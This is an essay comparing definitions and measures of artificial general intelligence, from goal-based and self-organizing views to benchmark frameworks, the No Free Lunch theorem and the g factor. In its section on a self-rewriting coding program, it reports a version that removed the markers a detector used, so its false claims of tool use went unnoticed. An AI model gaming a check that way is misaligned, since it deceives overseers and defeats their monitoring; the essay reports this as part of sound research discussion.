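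Bennett thinks Legg and Hutter's definition implicitly accepts the thesis, and he rejects the separation. In his view, a body already implies goals, and a system's purpose is what it does. A battery-powered robot, for example, has to return to its charger to keep working, whatever goal its programmer intended.

The point about bodies is sensible but compatible with a moderate version of the thesis. A body can make some goals likely and others impractical while leaving a huge number open. For example, the same robot could clean a floor or spread dirt over it, and would need to recharge either way.

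The claim that a system's purpose is what it does is more problematic, because it brings back the problem of the twitching creature. If the robot vacuum cleaner with the swapped cables hits the furniture, then hitting the furniture would be its purpose, and it would count as succeeding. Bennett can avoid this conclusion because he also lets the people around a system judge whether it succeeds. But then the system's purpose depends on what those people want as well as on what it does.

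### A program that rewrites itself

Goertzel's early self-organizing programs led to no practical applications. A more recent system, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), has done better, although it depends less on self-organization than its name suggests. It is a coding program that edits its own code, such as its tools for editing files, but leaves the existing language model it uses unchanged.

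The archive starts with one version of the program. In each round, the system picks a version from the archive, and that version proposes a change to itself. The new version then attempts a set of programming problems and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The system is more likely to pick versions with higher scores, but also those with few descendants, so a mediocre version can lead to a better one many rounds later.

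The original system solved 20% of the problems that Zhang and colleagues used from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, and the best version solved 50%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Keeping a varied population and self-modification both helped, since the system did worse when the researchers removed the archive and also when they kept the part that proposed changes from improving.

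The score was explicit. The researchers chose the benchmarks, and the results helped determine which versions had descendants. The program could rewrite its methods but not the standard for judging them. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the program from claiming to have used tools that it hadn't used. One version raised its score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on, so its false claims continued undetected. This looks much more like an agent pursuing a reward than a system abandoning goals.

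An older experiment comes closer to searching without a target. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. Selecting the robots that got closest to the exit solved the harder maze in only 3 of 40 runs, because the direct way led into dead ends. Selecting the robots that ended up somewhere new solved it in 39 of 40. So ignoring a goal can sometimes work better than pursuing it. But novelty was also a score, and Lehman and Stanley defined "new" as a new place in the maze. They also knew where the exit was, so they could count the successes.

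Neither experiment produced a system that set its own measure of success. Evidence for self-organization would be stronger if a program replaced its designers' measure with another and then did well at things that neither measure had rewarded.

### How far a fixed objective has gone

The broadest AI systems so far are language models, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text. This objective is very simple, and the rule for scoring predictions stays the same throughout this training. Bennett prefers other approaches but grants that this kind of training, on ever more data and computing power, has dominated recent AI. His example is GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and could write essays and code. He objects that such models need enormous amounts of energy and too many examples.

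AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, also had a fixed objective, but it could only play Go. A fixed objective can therefore produce either a narrow system or a broad one, probably depending on the range of abilities it requires. Winning at Go requires a few abilities at an extreme level, while predicting text about law, cookery and football requires many. This fits Silver and colleagues' idea that a simple objective can produce many abilities in a rich enough environment, though they had trial-and-error learning in mind rather than text prediction.

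Supporters of self-organization can reasonably reply that the text used to train language models came from people who had argued, traded and changed their minds for centuries, with no programmer to set their objectives. On this view, the models inherited much of their breadth from an open-ended process. Researchers could test this by training a system on a fixed objective in a rich simulated world that contained nothing people had written or made. If the system became about as broad as a language model, the goal view could explain general intelligence with much less appeal to self-organization. If it stayed narrow however large it grew, Weinbaum and Veitas's case would be stronger than it is now.

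### Who needs which model

The goal model is the better choice for an employer who wants to know whether a machine can do a job, or a researcher comparing two machines. It lets them define success beforehand and then find out if they were wrong about the machine. It is also closer to what most people mean by general intelligence, which is something a person or a machine has at a particular time, however it came about.

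Self-organization is the better starting point for explaining how a system came to have its goals, or for predicting what will happen to those goals once thousands of copies influence one another. So far, though, the theory is mostly useful for deciding what to examine. Engineers running a program that rewrites itself should watch for new goals, but to recognize a bad one they will still need to decide which outcomes they want.

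## Generality measured against human abilities

Testing a machine by how well it achieves goals requires choosing the goals. Many researchers choose things that people can do, because people are the only widely accepted example of broad intelligence, and psychologists and employers have long tested them. Legg and Hutter defined their measure without reference to people, so they couldn't say where a person would fall on it. Legg has since co-written two frameworks that compare machines directly with people.

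### The work people are paid for

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, earlier proposed an *employment test*, which requires machines with human-level intelligence to be able to do the jobs people do for pay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes this test as even more demanding than requiring a robot to earn a university degree. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include computer programmer and financial examiner, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a program without a body could not do some of them.

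The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) suggests that it doesn't, citing OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021. But the closure came three years after the charter, so it is weak evidence of what the charter's writers meant.

"Most" is also ambiguous. Suppose a town has 70 cleaners and carers who earn 20,000 a year and 30 programmers and accountants who earn 60,000. A machine outperforms all the programmers and accountants but none of the cleaners and carers. It can do the work of 30% of the town's workers, who earn 56% of the wages, so it is an AGI if "most" is measured by wages but not if it is measured by number of workers.

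If competition from the machine cut the programmers' and accountants' pay to 20,000, their share of the wages would fall to 30%. The machine would then no longer count as an AGI by either method, though it could still do everything it could do before. Anyone who counts by pay therefore has to specify the date of the wages they use. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, counts by pay. Fletcher and Khan report that an AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" when an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. He would call AI "transformative", a word he prefers to AGI, once it passes the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

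The word "valuable" is also a problem. Parents usually aren't paid for the same work that nannies are paid to do. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which markets price only indirectly. A machine that writes slightly worse contracts than lawyers do, for a hundredth of the cost, could also take most of their work without outperforming them.

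In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers a standard that AI would meet if employers preferred hiring it to hiring a person for almost any job. Writing in 2026, he thought AI clearly hadn't met it. Some people reply that AI already has the raw intelligence and only needs better software around it. Todd answers that AI's skills themselves still fall short in some areas, and that any missing software would have to be built before AI counted as AGI.

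Morris and colleagues want the definition to depend on what a system *can* do, because laws or public opinion may prevent a capable system from being used. Profit is an even less direct measure of ability. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to 100 billion dollars in profits. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent.

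OpenAI may now care less about the term "AGI". Its *Our principles* (2026) still mentions "other AGI efforts", but heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the company as shifting its attention from future AGI towards present concerns.

### Levels of breadth and depth

Morris and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, compared nine earlier definitions. All nine emphasized generality to some degree, but some set no standard of performance, and Morris and colleagues think a definition of AGI needs both. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality* is the range of tasks it does that well. Deep Blue, for example, had very high performance and almost no generality. They proposed these levels:

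| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | people doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none in 2023 |
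| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none in 2023 |

From level 2 up, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. Suppose 20 adults in a group of 1,000 can translate Hungarian, and a machine translates it better than 5 of them. The machine is better than 985 of the 1,000 adults, or 98.5%, but better than only a quarter of those who can translate Hungarian, so Morris and colleagues would not rate it Competent at this task.

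To reach a level, a general system must meet the threshold on *most* cognitive tasks. Physical tasks aren't required, but learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help are. Suppose testers choose ten tasks, and a system's percentiles are 99, 99, 99, 95, 92, 92, 60, 55, 30 and 10. If "most" means six tasks out of ten, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means eight, the system is a Competent AGI, and if it means nine, the system falls below Competent.

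Morris and colleagues decline to set the proportion of tasks a system must be able to do to reach a level, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, since people aren't good at everything either. They also write that testers can show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. These two positions are hard to reconcile unless someone decides how many failures are too many. They don't offer a benchmark, but they want one that testers can keep adding tasks to, because nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do.

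The scheme has five grades of performance above "No AI", but only two of generality, narrow and general. A program that plays fifty board games doesn't fit well under either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. This is an improvement, but someone still has to decide what counts as one task, as with Bennett's tasks.

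Unlike OpenAI, Morris and colleagues don't require an AGI to be autonomous. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone, and note that people might choose not to let an AGI act alone.

### The abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They drew on the psychology of intelligence testing to decide which abilities to include.

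The g factor reflects the positive correlations among people's scores on all kinds of mental test, but some scores are more closely related than others. Someone's vocabulary, for example, probably predicts their knowledge of history better than it predicts how fast they can match symbols. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method for finding a few underlying factors that could explain such patterns. The *Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory* combines the results of more than a century of this work. It puts the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling the gist of a story, at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now draw on the theory.

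Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI. They published these results in 2025:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
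| On-the-spot reasoning | work out a sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | summarize a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognize a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
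| Speed | draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The 30-point rise between GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) came mostly from reasoning, mathematics and hearing, while neither model could store new long-term memories. The exact totals are less reliable than the general pattern, because people grade the tasks by hand and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other graders might reach different totals. In August 2026 their website still gave scores only for these two models, so the figures date from 2025 and don't show how current systems would score.

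A score of 100 is also a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it requires mastery of all the tested abilities, not just a college degree. A deaf professor would lose points for auditory processing, but few people would say she lacks general intelligence.

### A machine that can't form new memories

Suppose a machine gets full marks in nine of the ten domains but zero in the tenth because it can't store new memories. Its overall score is 90% if the domains are weighted equally, or 0% if the overall score is that of the weakest domain. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this case, which they compare to amnesia. They warn that the total could be misleading and recommend publishing each domain's score alongside it.

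Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between these two rules. He uses the *generalized mean*, which raises each of the *n* scores to a power *p*, averages the results and then reverses the power:

AGI_*p* = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. As *p* falls without limit, only the lowest score matters. Fourati's final measure is the average of AGI_*p* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. He replaces any score of zero with a tiny positive number, because otherwise a single zero would reduce many results to zero.

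Compare the forgetful machine with another that scores 80% in every domain, using a millionth of full marks in place of zero:

| Rule | Forgetful machine | Even machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% | 80% |
| Fourati's measure | about 38% | 80% |
| Geometric mean | about 25% | 80% |
| Weakest domain | 0% | 80% |

The forgetful machine scores higher only on the ordinary average. Its geometric mean is 25% instead of 0 because a tiny number replaced its zero score. If that number were a trillionth, the geometric mean would be about 6%.

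On Fourati's measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. The ordinary average of the GPT-5 scores he used is 58% (a point higher than in Hendrycks and colleagues' current version). He thinks 24% is more realistic than 58%, partly because GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's benchmark. This is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance.

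The ordinary average is useful for tracking whether new models are improving, because progress in any domain raises it. It also suits a manager who can give each task to whichever machine or person does it best. The weakest-domain rule is better for someone who plans to leave a machine unsupervised in a job that needs every ability. A robot carer that forgets each night which medicines the patient has taken is dangerous, however good it is at mathematics. But few jobs need all ten abilities, so an employer would do better to compare the machine's score in each domain with what the job requires.

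The weakest-domain score also depends on how researchers divide the mind into domains. If they combined memory storage, where the forgetful machine scores 0, with memory retrieval, where it scores 100, the machine would score 50 for memory. Its weakest-domain score would then rise from 0 to 50, although it still couldn't remember anything new. The ordinary average would change less, from 90 to about 94. Even with equal weights, memory counts for more if it is split into several domains. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a definition of intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance", and choosing the weights depends partly on what someone values.

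This choice matters less for people, because those who are strong in one area tend to be strong in others. Someone with full marks in nine domains would rarely score zero in the tenth, except perhaps after a brain injury. Machines often have a *jagged profile*, with abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others, so a single number leaves out more information about them.

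### Profiles in place of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of these. The framework doesn't calculate a total score across the ten.

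They plan to give people and machines the same tasks, keep the tasks private so developers can't train on them, and have outsiders check the results. For each faculty, they would then report what percentage of the people the machine outperformed. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems. Good tests exist for some faculties, but tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition have large gaps.

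One example is a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities are correlated, so the real proportion would be higher, though still well below half. A machine could therefore fall short of this profile and still have a better set of abilities than most people.

### Which people, and with which tools

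Fletcher and Khan object that "human-level" could refer to the best person at a task, an average person or one chosen at random. Morris and colleagues compare machines with people who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues propose comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The same machine can be human-level compared with one group but not another, as with the Hungarian translator.

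The comparison group should depend on the question. A hospital that wants a machine to read X-rays should compare it with radiologists, because it would never ask a random adult to do the job. Someone who wants to know whether a machine has general intelligence should compare it with ordinary adults, who clearly have it. A standard that most people would fail measures something other than general intelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Gary Marcus, who helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, of later adopting requirements closer to superintelligence.

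Comparing machines with people leaves out abilities that people don't have, however carefully the comparison group is chosen. Burnell and colleagues give the example of lidar, which senses distance with laser light, and expect machines to develop other abilities that don't fit their list of abilities. Some critics object more fundamentally that humans are specialists too.

Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users get the whole system. But a model's score then depends partly on its *harness*, the software that feeds it inputs, stores its memory and carries out its actions. They say that crediting the model for a better harness would be like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A history test taken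 with internet access shows how well a system searches rather than what it remembers. At a minimum, Burnell and colleagues require that human participants get the same tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of tools. They think developers use strengths in one area to cover weaknesses in another, for example by giving huge amounts of text to a model that can't store memories. They say this is expensive and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information. If so, a long enough task would expose the weakness even with the tool allowed. A system that managed such tasks by writing itself notes would have solved the practical problem, whether or not psychologists would count the notes as memory.

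Morris and colleagues leave the matter open and suggest that it may depend on the task. They give the example of a self-driving car, which is best compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver the car would replace.

### Tests designed for people

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that designers of human tests assume everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. For example, psychologists ask people to repeat a list of digits backwards because people who can hold more in mind also tend to reason better. A cheap computer can reverse a million digits but can't reason at all. The test measures the same skill in both, but the result is evidence of other abilities only in people.

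Training makes this worse, because a model may have seen the test questions or others very like them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and writing new ones. They also define each ability by a description of the task, not by a fixed set of questions, so a model can't pass just by memorizing their examples. Burnell and colleagues would use several kinds of test for each faculty, since the format of any one test may raise or lower a machine's score.

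These precautions help show that a machine has the tested ability, but not that the ten domains are the right way to divide a machine's abilities. CHC theory came from correlations among people's test scores, and researchers would have to look for similar patterns among machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies finding that many abilities of AI systems rise with the computing power used to train them. That suggests machines may have a common factor too, but it could come from the amount of computing power and have little to do with what produces the g factor in people.

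Davis also doubts that human-level abilities predict how useful a machine will be, because a new technology often changes the whole process instead of taking over one person's part in it. Burnell and colleagues accept that their tests can't replace trying a system on the actual work, and that researchers still have to find out how each faculty affects performance at that work.

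## Whether any intelligence is truly general

Researchers who compare machines with people usually assume that people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, denied this on a podcast in late 2025. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, and he called people's apparent generality an illusion. He and three colleagues later made this argument in a paper that also proposes a replacement for AGI as the goal of AI research.

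### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) suggest two reasons why people call human intelligence general. An educated adult can do many different things, such as walking, planning and thinking abstractly, and people can also learn to specialize in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, because each defines generality by what people can do and then presents people as the model of it.

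One view is that evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, so the tasks that feel easy are often the ones that mattered most. Walking across a cluttered room takes a person no thought but is hard for a robot, while chess is hard for people and easy for computers. AI researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Programs that aren't very hard to write play far better than he does, so he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. If that is the best human adaptation can do at chess, they argue, people can't adapt to just anything and feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots.

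Carlsen's losses to computers show that people aren't the best possible chess players, but they don't show that human intelligence is narrow. A decathlete can likewise lose to specialist sprinters and still be a versatile athlete. Morris and colleagues separate performance from generality for this reason. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that a wide range counts only if people perform decently across it, and that "decent" always means decent for a person. That is a fair point, though it applies to the word "good" as much as to "general".

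They also mention echolocation as something animals can do at a high level and people can't. Bats are much better at it, but some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, so the limits of human ability aren't sharp and can shift with practice.

The claim about blind spots is harder to test. People know they can't see ultraviolet light or multiply twenty-digit numbers in their heads, and have built machines for both. There may be other gaps nobody has noticed, but nobody can count those, so they are weak evidence that the human range is small.

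### General or universal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. As The Decoder reports, Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system must specialize to some degree in what it is learning. But he said that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems, and compared them to Turing machines, idealized computers with unlimited memory that can run any program. He added that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but it is amazing that people invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk agreed, writing "Demis is right", according to the investing platform Webull.

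Hassabis's point about invention is good, because the human brain has no built-in knowledge of chess, science or aircraft. His comparison with Turing machines is weaker, because being able to run any program is much easier than being able to learn anything. A clerk with unlimited paper and time could work through a chess program by hand and beat Carlsen without understanding the game. If the program examines a million positions a second and the clerk takes an hour over each, the clerk would need about 114 years, working nonstop, to reproduce one second of the program's computation.

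The claim about learning anything computable is also false if taken literally. For any program that predicts the next digit in a series of zeros and ones, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting series is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however much time and memory it has. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in the 1960s. The series is contrived, though, and Hassabis could still claim that people can learn nearly anything anyone would want to learn.

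Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they haven't confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. They think people can do neither. They doubt that brains are even roughly equivalent to Turing machines, but say that even if they were, people's finite memory, time and attention would limit them to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

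A counting argument supports the view that human intelligence is specialized. LeCun discussed specialization and Boolean functions in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. A Boolean function is a rule that turns yes-or-no signals into a yes-or-no answer. Ten signals can arrive in 1,024 combinations, and a rule must give an answer for each, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and no brain could represent more than a minute fraction of the rules for that many signals.

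But no computer could either. Nearly all of these rules are lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would have reason to learn. If general intelligence required them, no physical system could have it, and the word "general" would be useless for telling systems apart. Someone who calls a person general and a chess program narrow means a much smaller set of problems.

### Three requirements for a definition

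Goldfeder and colleagues require a useful definition of AGI to be:

- **feasible**, so that nothing makes the goal impossible in theory;
- **internally consistent**, so that a definition that claims generality is general in some meaningful way;
- **assessable**, so that researchers can measure progress and derive subgoals from it.

They think the well-known definitions all fail. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, which is inconsistent because human thinking isn't general. Chollet's measure is also inconsistent, because he grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Legg and Hutter's definition isn't feasible, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. OpenAI's definition can't be assessed, because testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing list of tasks.

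The consistency requirement is too strict. We call a hospital general even though it doesn't treat every possible illness. An article discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* similarly argues that we don't need exact boundaries to recognize people as clear examples of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as something that lacks it.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score, so it can rank two agents even if no practical machine comes near the top. The objection to it is mistaken because the formula doesn't set a score that machines must reach. The formula's dependence on the reference machine is a much more serious problem.

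Goldfeder and colleagues defend arguing about words when those words name the goal of a whole field. They say a mistaken idea of generality hides how to build a general system and encourages researchers to settle for imitating people. The worry about imitation seems reasonable, because a laboratory that wanted a machine to detect earthquakes from faint vibrations would learn little from comparing it with an ordinary adult.

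### Whether "important" is clearer than "general"

Their replacement is *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to useful tasks that people can't do. It doesn't have to be good at all of these tasks already. They measure SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, but they reject the word "general" and Chollet's use of people as the benchmark. They suggest that systems could learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of the world, though the definition requires no particular design.

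How fast a system learns depends on whether speed is measured in time or in examples. A program that becomes unbeatable at a new card game by playing ten million games overnight has learned in less time than a person would need, but from far more games. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency under realistic limits on resources but don't say how to trade time against examples. Measuring speed also doesn't avoid the problem they found in OpenAI's definition, because a tester still has to choose which new tasks the system should learn.

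They also describe SAI inconsistently. In their abstract, the system must be able to exceed people at anything *important* that people can do. In the formal definition, it must exceed them at *any* task they can do, and usefulness matters only for tasks people can't do. The formal definition would therefore require the system to be better than people at whistling through a blade of grass, which the abstract presumably would not.

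They admit that they haven't defined utility or decided how to tell which tasks are important. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria, but leave the choice to others because they consider it largely independent of their argument. But the choice can decide whether a system qualifies. Suppose a machine can learn every useful task outside the human range except reading a lost ancient script. It falls short if scholars decide what is useful, but it may pass if usefulness means economic value. The importance of a task also changes over time. Factoring very large numbers was mostly a pastime for mathematicians until the 1970s, when cryptographers began to base codes on how hard it is.

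"Important" is no more exact than "general", but it may be less misleading, because somebody clearly has to judge what is important, whereas "general" can sound like a plain fact about a machine. A hospital or a government could also list the tasks it considers important and test machines on them.

### No Free Lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues use the *No Free Lunch theorem* to argue that full generality isn't feasible. Roughly, the theorem is that if every possible problem counts equally, no learning method is better than any other on average. David Wolpert published this version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved a version for search methods in 1997.

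To see why, imagine a shop that may be open or closed on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, which gives eight possible timetables. Two learners see what happens on Monday and Tuesday and must predict Wednesday. The Copier predicts that Wednesday will be like Tuesday, and the Contrarian predicts the opposite.

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | open | right | wrong |
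| open | open | closed | wrong | right |
| open | closed | open | wrong | right |
| open | closed | closed | right | wrong |
| closed | open | open | right | wrong |
| closed | open | closed | wrong | right |
| closed | closed | open | wrong | right |
| closed | closed | closed | right | wrong |

Each is right in four of the eight cases, and so is every other learner, because two timetables fit whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday. The shop is open on Wednesday in one and closed in the other, so any prediction is right for exactly one of them.

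This works only because all eight timetables count equally, which amounts to assuming that the past doesn't help predict the future. Real shops aren't like that. Suppose the shop has a 40% chance of being open on all three days, a 40% chance of being closed on all three, and a 3⅓% chance of following each of the other six timetables. The Copier is then right about 87% of the time and the Contrarian about 13%.

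The real world has a great deal of structure of this sort. Objects persist, gravity works the same way from day to day, and most sentences follow grammar. By contrast, fewer than one in a thousand of all possible long series of zeros and ones can be shortened by more than ten bits, so a theorem that counts all series equally is mostly about noise. It also doesn't apply directly to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight. The theorem does show that a learner has to assume something about the world, but assuming that the world has regularities, and that simple ones are common, helps with an enormous number of tasks.

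Goldfeder and colleagues also put the argument in terms of energy. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist with a few tasks should beat it. This would follow if the tasks had nothing in common, but someone who learns arithmetic doesn't have to learn it again for cooking, carpentry and tax returns. Goldfeder and colleagues recognize that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for room in the model.

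Their favourite example is AlphaFold, which became very good at predicting protein shapes because its makers designed and trained it for that. They doubt that one AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match it, unless the AI developed specialized parts of its own. This exception makes their claim hard to refute, because if one broad system beat all the specialists, they could say that it had become several specialists inside. They may be right, and the brain arguably works this way, but a system that contains specialists for most things is what many people mean by a general system.

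### General relative to what

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) accepts that a learner needs assumptions and builds them into the definition of AGI. Under this definition, anyone who calls an agent an AGI must also specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources.

The agent must then meet nine conditions. One is breadth, which means it is likely to succeed at a task picked at random. It must also adapt to a task within a limited number of steps, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills, and cope with small changes in a task. Finally, it must pursue goals, use tools to improve its performance, judge its own chances of success accurately, and obey any constraints.

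Majumdar's first result is that the same agent can be an AGI under one mix of tasks but not under another. Majumdar proves this by comparing a world that contains only a task the agent does well with a world that contains only a task it does badly. The result is correct about the agent's average scores, but it shows a weakness in the definition. The breadth condition is supposed to exclude systems that are good at only one thing, yet a chess program satisfies it if every task is chess, so how much breadth the definition requires depends on whoever chooses the tasks.

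Majumdar's formal theorem covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate, so it doesn't support the more dramatic claim that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI. Suppose an assistant at a law firm may fail at up to 5% of requests and currently fails at 2%. If 4% of its work is replaced by a kind of request it always gets wrong, it fails at 0.96 × 2% + 4%, or 5.92%, and loses its AGI status. If 2% is replaced, it fails at 3.96% and keeps that status. Only an agent already at its limit can fail the breadth condition after an arbitrarily small change.

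The result about robustness has a similar problem. The condition allows performance to drop in a certain share of cases, but the proof treats a drop in even one case in a million as a failure, so it works only if the permitted share is zero.

Another theorem limits the expected gap between an agent's average score on *n* practice tasks and its true average, when scores run from 0 to 1. The limit is √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* is how much information the agent has kept from those tasks. With *I* = 2 and *n* = 100, the expected gap is at most 0.2. A smaller *I* gives a smaller limit, since an agent that has kept little from its practice tasks can't have memorized their answers. Majumdar concludes that practice scores are poor evidence when *I* is small, which is the opposite of what the formula suggests.

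The last group of results concerns certification. *Rice's theorem* rules out a program that can always tell from any program's code whether it has a particular kind of behaviour. For example, someone could write a program that carries out a long calculation and then behaves like an AGI. To certify it, a checker would have to know whether the calculation ends, which no general method can determine. Majumdar infers that no program can certify AGIs, and that a system can't improve itself by checking that each new version is an AGI.

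Rice's theorem probably does not apply here, because Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. A checker can stop an agent when its time runs out and mark the task as failed. The problem might still be undecidable with infinitely many tasks and no fixed limit on their length, but the proof would have to show this. Even if the result holds, it rules out only a checker that is right about *every* agent. No program can decide for all programs whether they stop, but a program that prints "hello" and ends clearly does. A self-improving system could likewise adopt only new versions that it knew how to check.

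It remains sensible to ask people to specify the tasks, the scoring and the budget. Generality can depend on these choices and still be real. A car's speed is relative too, but drivers rarely need to add "relative to the road".

### What the g factor does and doesn't show

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which we would not expect if people had a collection of unrelated specialisms. He attributed these correlations to a general factor, *g*, which accounts for about 40 to 50% of the differences among people on a typical set of tests.

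The arithmetic is simple when every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*. The first component, which is the single weighted total that captures as much of the variation as possible, then accounts for

[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

of that variation. Four tests with correlations of 0.5 give 62.5%. Four unrelated tests give 25%, which is just one test's share.

It is tempting to conclude that all the tests draw on one ability. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that they needn't. Suppose people have four completely independent abilities, A, B, C and D, and each of four tests adds up three of them:

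| Test | Abilities it uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, D |
| 3 | A, C, D |
| 4 | B, C, D |

Any two tests share two of their three abilities, so their correlation is ⅔ and the first component accounts for 75% of the variation. That is a very strong general factor, but the four tests have no ability in common.

Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities that start out separate may instead strengthen one another as a child grows. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading teaches more words. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway later argued that many tests overlap in their demands on attention and mental control, so a weakness in these abilities lowers people's scores on all of them. The correlations alone aren't enough to choose between these accounts and Spearman's.

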